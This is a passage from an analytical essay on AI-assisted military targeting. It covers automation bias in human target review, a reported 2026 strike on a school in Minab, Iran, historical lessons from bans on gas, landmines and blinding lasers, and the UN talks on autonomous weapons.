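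Some of Schwarz's own evidence counts against his argument. The officers wanted an explanation of the software's output that a colleague could challenge, and they abandoned many systems that could not provide one. That looks like a real safeguard, at least for targets they had time to check. Schwarz also cannot know whether pilots would have refused to bomb without a list of individual targets. American airmen destroyed much of urban Japan in 1945 using maps and industrial surveys, and they too described their targets as military.

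If the missile really was there, the officer had a reason to attack and not a pretext, and a defender of the Israeli campaign could say that an individual justification for each attack is exactly what the law requires. This is right about distinction, but finding a missile does not settle whether destroying it was worth hundreds of lives. A generous casualty allowance can make it look as if someone has already made that judgment.

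The harder case is when each attack was proportionate on its own. Planners usually apply the proportionality test to one attack at a time, and lawyers disagree about how much they must also consider the harm from earlier attacks. A family that loses its home in one strike, its clinic in another and its water supply in a third suffers all three losses together, though a different officer may have approved each strike. The daily limit of 500 was a crude attempt to count harm across attacks, and the army abandoned it three days into the war.

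## Speed, volume and the weakening of human review

As software proposes more targets and staffs split the work into smaller tasks, officers may still approve every strike but put less and less judgment into each approval. The law requires them to verify a target only as far as is feasible. Because they can check much less in 20 seconds than in half an hour, an army can lower the standard of checking just by setting a faster pace.

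Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, is one of several ways review can fail. Even reviewers who distrust the machine may have too little time to find its mistakes. When many people each handle part of a target file, each may assume that someone else has checked the rest. These problems need different remedies. Training against automation bias will not help a reviewer who has an hour left to check 40 files, and more time will not help if nobody thinks the check is their job.

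### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and helps the crew fire at them. While the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A sailor reported a transponder code that the crew associated with F-14 fighters, perhaps because his equipment had picked up a military plane on the ground. Others called out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

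Aegis had recorded the plane climbing the whole time. The Navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed and that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role in the mistake. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had believed the numbers on their screens, so this was close to the opposite of automation bias.

The equipment did make those numbers easy to misread. The large displays showed where an aircraft was but not whether it was climbing, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate with older equipment, judged the same aircraft harmless. But his ship was not in a gunfight, which may explain the difference better than the equipment does.

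### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly planes. Their mistakes killed allied airmen, but the same kind of mistake could also kill civilians.

On March 23 a Patriot battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile, and the Tornado's own identification signal was apparently not working. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria for such missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, and the crew's training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The battery was also still waiting for communications equipment that would have connected it to people with a wider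 view of the airspace. On April 2 Patriots near Karbala shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile.

Automation bias explains these cases better than it explains the Vincennes, although time pressure contributed too. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Some of that trust was justified, since Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and hit at least eight. A crew that hesitates to fire at a real missile may also die. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same war, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms.

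### Experiments on trusting machines

In a war, it is hard to tell whether a machine's bad recommendation caused a mistake or whether people would have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can find out in an experiment, because they control when the machine is wrong and who sees its advice.

In a 1999 study, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flight task. All the students had gauges that they knew were always right, and half also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to prompt, students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

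Professionals make the same mistake. Mosier, Skitka and others put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. All the pilots who faced it shut down the engine. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

A 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch may come closest to the work of image analysts. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

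| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the cases wrong when the machine misled them.

People also miss errors more often when errors are rare. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. By analogy, an analyst who has approved 200 correct target files in a row may struggle to notice the one with a school in it, so a more accurate system could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

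Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) examined the question in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the aid was described as highly competent. If officers behave the same way, a two-day course on AI could make them worse reviewers.

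That is a guess based on the answers of ordinary adults. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes a little closer to the people who would do this work by comparing cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. But cadets have not yet had to approve targets while tired and under pressure from a commander waiting for the list.

Laboratory experiments are good evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes people would not otherwise make, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in war, partly because the researchers choose how often the machine is wrong and no lives are at stake. Real stakes might make officers more careful, and some research finds that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. But fatigue, rank and anger at the enemy could have the opposite effect. The experiments also leave out shared responsibility almost entirely, because each participant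 usually works alone and knows the answer is their own.

### Twenty seconds or half an hour

The shortest recorded review times come from unnamed Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. This check could catch women whom the program had flagged by mistake, but not civilian men. If a list of 1,000 people includes 100 civilians, ten of them women, checking everyone's sex without error still leaves 90 civilians on the list. The IDF says its analysts verify every target independently.

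The time that review takes is simple to calculate, if one person looks at each target once.

| Targets | At 20 seconds each | At 30 minutes each | Eight-hour shifts needed at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |
| 37,000 | 206 hours | 18,500 hours | 2,313 |

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. One person could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but spending half an hour on each would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts to finish the same day.

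But the number of strikes per day does not show how long each review took. Planners had prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war. The IDF said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The Pentagon has not published its review times, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resembled the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

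A rich country could also afford to spend half an hour checking each target. A single Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million, which would pay for far more than 500 hours of an analyst's time. Maven also reduces the staff needed to process targets, and commanders could assign the freed staff to check them. Lack of evidence is probably the harder limit, since an analyst with half an hour and no recent photograph may learn no more than one with 20 seconds.

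The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots hurried because they thought something was about to hit them. The officer in Gaza was reviewing names on a list, and his own army's demand for targets set the pace. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that under such conditions judgment becomes a procedure, and asks whether operators can realistically question the output. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

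### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, a Saturday and a school day, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, a city about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers heard of explosions in Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. and began calling parents to pick up their children. One father came for his ten-year-old and offered two small relatives a ride home, but they said their own father was on the way. The first father heard explosions ten minutes after leaving.

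The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but witnesses put it around half an hour later. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and the second struck less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). Some accounts mention three strikes on the school. The attack also hit other buildings in the compound. Munitions experts who examined a video for the Post saw what appeared to be a Tomahawk, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has, hitting a building near the school.

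### An old entry in the database

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building as part of the base. The Post found that a wall had separated the two since 2015, that the school had its own entrance by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The building was still on an American target list when the war began.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for this entry the responsible office was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command. It is a bad sign if someone who knows the system cannot say which office had to check an entry. The New York Times (2026) also reports that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea more than on Iran's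 navy.

An American official told the AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery never became widely enough known among military and intelligence staff. A surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but those findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points to flaws in the DIA's databases and a delay in moving from one to another.

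Commanders had one more chance to catch the error, because the Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Anonymous sources told CNN's Cohen, for *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

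If they are right, automation bias explains little of what happened. As on the Vincennes, people acted against correct information in the system. The file stayed wrong for a decade because responsibility for it was spread out, and nobody corrected it at the end because they were in a hurry. A warning that a file is old does not show that there is a school at the address, and commanders who saw such warnings on a large share of their targets may have stopped taking them seriously. But 13 people could have re-checked 1,000 files in about a week, spending half an hour on each.

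### How many people died

The death toll is uncertain, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out, and partly because the blast left many bodies unrecognizable.

| Source | Dead | Children among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the first day, according to the Associated Press | At least 108 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | Most |
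| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 students |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The figure of 168 children probably comes from confusing the total death toll with the number of children killed. Totals near 156 seem the most reliable. Airwars identified by name all 157 people it counted as killed, and none of the children among them was older than 13. The prosecutor, whose count includes a six-month-old fetus, had no obvious reason to lower a number that Iran had turned into a symbol. Iranian soccer players wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168".

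### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the American damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. The military then opened a formal investigation. According to Michigan Public (2026), it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the attack. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command still had it in July, and only a handful of officers could read the interviews, so those still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

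As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, normally from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". An American official said instead that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years. That may be so, but in 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that it had killed ten civilians by mistake in Kabul.

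President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had hit the school. In July he said that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that a report could ever be conclusive. By mid-September his administration had not directly accepted responsibility or published the findings.

### The UN finding

That month the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that hit a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports.

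According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The mission found no evidence of military use and classified the attack as indiscriminate. It also considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes its report as saying that the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

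The difference between negligence and recklessness matters because, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains, a serious violation is a war crime only if someone committed it deliberately or recklessly. If Cohen's sources are right about the warnings, commanders knew that their information was old, which supports the mission's finding. A defense lawyer would answer that knowing a file is old is not the same as knowing that children may be inside. The finding is also not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. But even an honest mistake would not excuse a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch thinks the United States clearly did not take them all.

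The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the Post's sources had described the building as a factory on the approved list, or mentioned an arms depot in the same area. An old file and a new report about a commander could both have contributed. If there was a new report, however, somebody had looked at the site recently, and neglect alone does not explain the failure.

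### People, old data and AI

Several former officials think people and stale data were at fault and that blaming AI is a distraction. One told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti adds that reviewers would normally recheck a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for the school.

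The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999, which killed three people, supports this view. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out its location by an unsound method. The databases that should have revealed the error still lacked the embassy's correct address three years after it had moved. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but no one who heard them stopped the attack. Neither AI nor volume can explain the error, because the Americans had no AI targeting software then and this was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign.

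Targeting software could contribute to a strike on a school mistaken for a barracks, even if every fact about the school came from a human's file, if it increases the number of targets an army can strike in a day but not the number its analysts can re-check. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the paper that older targets may not have received an updated review because of the operation's speed and scale. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Post that a faster tempo requires checks to catch such mistakes.

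This argument is plausible but unproven. American forces fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq in a single day in March 2003, long before Maven, so the large opening attack on Iran did not depend on AI. The commanders' reported decision to bypass the warnings is a more direct cause, and they could have made the same decision with paper files. This explanation is stronger on the present evidence, but it would be much weaker if commanders had planned for a pace they knew only the software could sustain.

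Minab may also be the wrong case for judging AI. Marijan points to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. In an investigation, The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

There is no such acknowledgment for Minab. Amnesty International USA noted that even the head of Anthropic said he did not know whether or how Claude had been used. The New York Times reported that American investigators have examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. The public does not know what they concluded or who approved the target. If Maven only displayed an old entry, a fresh look at the file would probably have saved the school. If Maven moved the building up the list, the reviewers were also approving a ranking, and a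 recent photograph would not have shown them how the software produced it.

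## Bans and mutual restraint: which held and which failed

In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with poison gas. He pointed out that in the previous war everybody had used gas and people had thought bombing open cities was forbidden, but now the reverse was true. He called this "simply a question of fashion changing". He was right about the reversal, since by 1944 the rules meant to restrain submarines and bombers had collapsed, while the restraint on gas had held in Europe for five years. The reasons why some restraints held and others failed matter for AI targeting because states are now discussing whether to ban or restrict some military uses of AI, as they once did with gas.

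### Promises that cost nothing

The Hague conference of 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, proposed the time limit. Nobody could steer a balloon or aim from one, so its bombs might fall on anyone, but Crozier thought a better aircraft might one day decide a battle and save lives. Governments accepted the ban easily because it took away no weapon they could use. When they met to renew it in 1907, steerable airships existed, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. Italy was therefore no longer bound by the ban when it bombed Libya in 1911.

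The same conference banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Both sides were soon firing gas shells too. Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 people in the First World War.

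No government adopted the draft air rules of 1923, so no government could breach them. The submarine protocol of 1936 was in force and had wide support, but within months of the outbreak of war Germany had reinterpreted it so that most of its limits no longer applied.

### Three explanations for the restraint on gas

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but many of the states that joined it, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to reply in kind. Both sides kept large stocks during the war and threatened to use them. Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. He was wrong, but his mistake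 may have helped keep Germany from using its nerve agents.

Fear of retaliation could also explain why restraint failed at sea, since by 1940 Germany had few merchant ships on the open ocean for Britain to sink in return. It doesn't explain why restraint failed in bombing, because Britain and Germany both had bombers and feared the other's, yet they were bombing each other's cities within a year of the war's start. It also doesn't easily explain why neither Germany nor the United States used gas weapons in 1945. Hitler had little left to lose by then, and American planners considered using gas on Iwo Jima, where the Japanese garrison could hardly have replied.

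The political scientist Richard Price offered a different explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argued that gas was no crueler than shells and was militarily useful, so neither cruelty nor uselessness can explain why people found it especially repugnant. States had condemned it in 1899, before anyone had used it on a large scale. The Geneva Protocol did not distinguish between lawful and unlawful uses of gas, so even gassing soldiers in a trench needed a justification that shelling them did not. Submarines and bombers had accepted uses, and arguments about them quickly turned to which ships or buildings they could attack. In 1943 President Roosevelt said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, although the Senate had never ratified the Protocol.

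There is good evidence that the taboo against gas influenced public opinion, but less evidence that it restrained leaders in an emergency. In the summer of 1940, the British prepared to spray mustard gas on any beach where German troops landed, and in a 1944 note Churchill called moral objections to gas absurd.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas in the Second World War. Legro ranked the rules limiting each by how specific they were, how long they had lasted and how widely states accepted them. By that ranking, the submarine rule should have held best, the gas rule second and the bombing rule worst, but the submarine rule failed early and the restraint on gas held. Legro concluded that military culture, an organization's settled beliefs about the right way to fight, predicted behavior better than the strength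 of the rule. The German submarine arm had organized itself around sinking merchant ships, and the RAF around strategic bombing. Neither the British nor the German army had much enthusiasm for gas, which would have contaminated ground their own troops had to cross.

Legro's account explains well why Britain pressed ahead with bombing while Germany, whose air force had trained mainly to support the army, was at first less committed to it. It fits the American navy less well. Before the war the navy had trained its submarines mostly to attack warships, but within hours of Pearl Harbor it ordered them to sink merchant ships without warning. A military may set its culture aside quickly when it has enough to gain.

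Churchill's military chiefs replied that gas would slow the Allied armies in France and invite retaliation. He dropped the idea, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The episode seems to fit all three explanations. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason for restraint in Europe, but it worked more easily because officers did not much want to use gas and everyone could recognize it.

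### Gas against people who could not reply

The record outside Europe supports this view. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol before it used mustard gas on Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own. Italian officials tried to conceal the attacks, and when that failed they called them reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China more than a thousand times, by Chinese counts. It did not use gas on American forces, and in 1944 its high command ordered an end to gas warfare in China, apparently because it feared American retaliation.

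Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and nerve agents the next year, mostly to break up mass infantry attacks. Iran had little or no gas to retaliate with, and the Security Council did not criticize Iraq by name until 1986. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people. In Syria, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013 killed hundreds of people; the American government put the toll at more than 1,400. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American bombing and handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chlorine and sarin.

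Italy gassed Ethiopians and Iraq gassed Kurds, but nobody gassed Londoners, which suggests that the taboo did not depend only on moral feeling. These cases still differ from the history of bombing, because Italy and Iraq denied or excused their use of gas and Syria never admitted to using it. The Iraqi attacks also helped persuade other states to agree to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned possession as well as use and provided for inspections. The rule on gas therefore recovered after serious breaches, which the 1936 submarine rule has never fully done.

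### Morrow's test of reciprocity

James Morrow, a political scientist, tested the role of retaliation in many more cases. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and his book *Order within Anarchy* (2014) examine wars between states from 1900 to 1991. For each pair of enemies, he rated each side's compliance with the rules on nine subjects, including gas, bombing, conduct at sea, prisoners of war and civilians, using four levels from full compliance to none. He then tested whether a country's conduct varied with its enemy's conduct, with which of the two had ratified the relevant treaty, and with whether the country was a democracy.

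The two sides in a war tended to comply to a similar degree, especially when both had ratified the treaty. Ratification on its own made democracies more likely to comply but had little effect on other governments. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes the difference partly to who can break the rule. A government can keep gas locked up, but any frightened or angry soldier can shoot a prisoner or a villager, and the enemy cannot easily tell whether a commander ordered it.

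Similar records on both sides do not prove that one was responding to the other, since a bitter war can make both behave badly for the same reason. Compliance with the ban on gas may also have been high partly because few armies had any. Morrow's results may still help explain why Valentino, Huth and Croco found that signing treaties did not reduce the intentional killing of civilians. Treaties seem to help most when each side can see what the other is doing and respond to it, which is often hardest with the treatment of civilians.

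### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular weapons. Sweden had raised the idea in the 1980s, and the Red Cross had spent years collecting evidence from eye doctors. The United States was developing several such weapons, and a Chinese company was already offering a portable one for sale. The Pentagon dropped its opposition in September 1995 and canceled its most advanced project weeks later.

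No army is known to have systematically blinded enemy troops with lasers since then. The protocol helped by giving officials a reason to stop programs that were close to production. But armies gave up little, because a soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy and the protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. It also does not cover blindness that results incidentally from these uses.

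### Leaving the landmine and cluster-munition treaties

Antipersonnel mines were harder to ban because armies had used them for decades and many officers valued them. When talks within the CCW produced only partial limits in 1996, Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban outside it. More than 160 states joined the resulting Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. No member left during the treaty's first 25 years in force.

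Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, in March 2025. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. Ukraine, which Russia has mined on a huge scale, announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, though the treaty has no provision for suspension.

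The governments that left argued that Russia was not bound by the ban, that mines could slow an invasion across a long border, and that they would map and fence their minefields. These are serious reasons. A mine laid on an empty border by a state that keeps records is much less dangerous to civilians than one scattered from a rocket. Opponents answer that mines outlast wars, that maps get lost, and that each departure makes the next easier. Five neighbors leaving within months of each other is some evidence for the last point, although they were also reacting to the same threat.

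These countries withdrew lawfully rather than violating the ban, and most members have stayed. But the countries that left had accepted the ban when they thought a large land war in Europe was unlikely, and they withdrew when one seemed possible. A ban can hold for decades without anyone learning whether its members would keep it if doing so put them at a disadvantage.

### What the bans that held had in common

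Four features seem to have helped restraint hold: a limit that leaves little to interpret, breaches that others can see, low military value, and an enemy able to retaliate. The ratings below are rough judgments made with hindsight.

| Ban | Bright line | Visible breaches | Military value | Credible retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from the air, 1899 and 1907 | Yes | Yes | Low, then high | Yes, between major powers | Major powers declined to renew it |
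| Draft air rules, 1923 | No | Partly | High | Yes, between major powers | No state adopted them |
| Submarine protocol, 1936 | No, since "merchant ship" was undefined | Partly | High | Weak against Germany | Failed within months |
| Gas, 1925 | Yes | Mostly | Moderate | Yes in Europe, no in Ethiopia or China | Held in Europe, failed elsewhere |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Fairly clear | Yes | Low | Yes | Has held |
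| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Moderate, and rising near Russia | Weak | Held among members until 2025 |

Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Low military value comes closest to distinguishing the successes from the failures. This is discouraging because it suggests that states mostly give up weapons they do not need. States could retaliate against bombing, but that did not prevent it, so the ability to retaliate is not enough on its own. The balloon ban was as clear as any, but it lasted only until the weapon became useful.

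### How AI targeting compares

AI targeting does badly on all four. No obvious line separates a program that searches photographs for trucks from one that ranks the trucks or one that recommends which to bomb first. Diplomats often propose "meaningful human control" as the standard, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and one who spends half an hour could both claim to exercise it.

Breaches would also be very hard to detect. Gas leaves traces in soil and blood, and a doctor can recognize a burned lung, but a bomb crater looks the same whether a program or an analyst chose the target. Even some of the people who make command-post software cannot see how it is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by Anthropic, records that the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon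 used its model and no technical means of enforcing its limits. Inspectors could in theory examine an army's logs, but the army would have to show them its intelligence, and staff could change a threshold as soon as the inspectors left. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender came from six officers who chose to talk.

Armed forces value targeting software highly, so they have the same motive to keep it that navies had to keep submarines. The threat of retaliation is also a weak deterrent, because if one army speeds up its targeting, its enemy is likely to do the same, and both may prefer that to restraint. So far armies have used these systems mainly against opponents with far weaker ones, in Gaza, Somalia and Iran, which resembles the history of gas in Ethiopia more than in Europe.

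A narrower promise may work better than a ban on the whole category. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is clear, breaking it offers little advantage, and each side has every reason to fear the other's mistakes, but neither can check that the other is complying. A comparable rule for conventional targeting might be that no army may attack a person solely because of a computed score. Armies could evade it by adding a token human check, though an investigator with access to the targeting file could look for evidence besides the score.

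### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks concern autonomous weapons, which attack without a human approving each target. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that users will often not know who or what these weapons will hit, or when and where. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the Red Cross and the UN want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that deliberately target people or whose effects the operator cannot predict.

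A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw a fairly clear line, much like the ban on blinding lasers. The main obstacle is the weapons' military value, since a drone that can attack without a radio link is useful where the enemy is jamming signals. Investigators might also be unable to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person had given the last command.

States have discussed these weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for the Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024. Such resolutions are not binding, but they make it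 harder to claim that most governments are content with the present rules.

The CCW held its review conference in Geneva the next month. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. CCW decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from a newsletter that favors a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. By about 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft no longer included a commitment to a protocol, only one to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

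A group of government experts now has a two-year mandate to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favored voluntary norms at the conference, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Russia is partly right, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any weapon. But those rules do not specify how much a person must do, and the majority wanted a treaty to settle that.

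The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that supports new law, who said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The group now has a deadline and a text to produce, which supports the chair's view, but the states most likely to use the weapons can still veto what happens in 2028.

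Some observers therefore want to move negotiations out of the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, which would be enough to start talks. A treaty without the main military powers could still stigmatize a weapon, and the landmine ban changed the behavior of some countries that never joined. But the withdrawals from that ban since 2025 show that members bordering a well-armed non-member may not stay.

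Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender or Maven. Those systems come under a broader UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 on AI in the military domain. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy goes further. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. It expressly covers decision support. Governments that endorse it say they will test their systems rigorously, train staff to reduce automation bias, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. These are sensible measures for the problems seen in target review. But the declaration is voluntary, it sets no minimum standard for any of these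 measures, and no one checks whether governments comply. The first version included a clear rule on human control of nuclear weapons, but the revised text of November 2023 omitted it. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth treats testing as an obstacle, so even the United States may no longer be following the declaration.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even without a treaty, a company that supplies the software can try to set limits by contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

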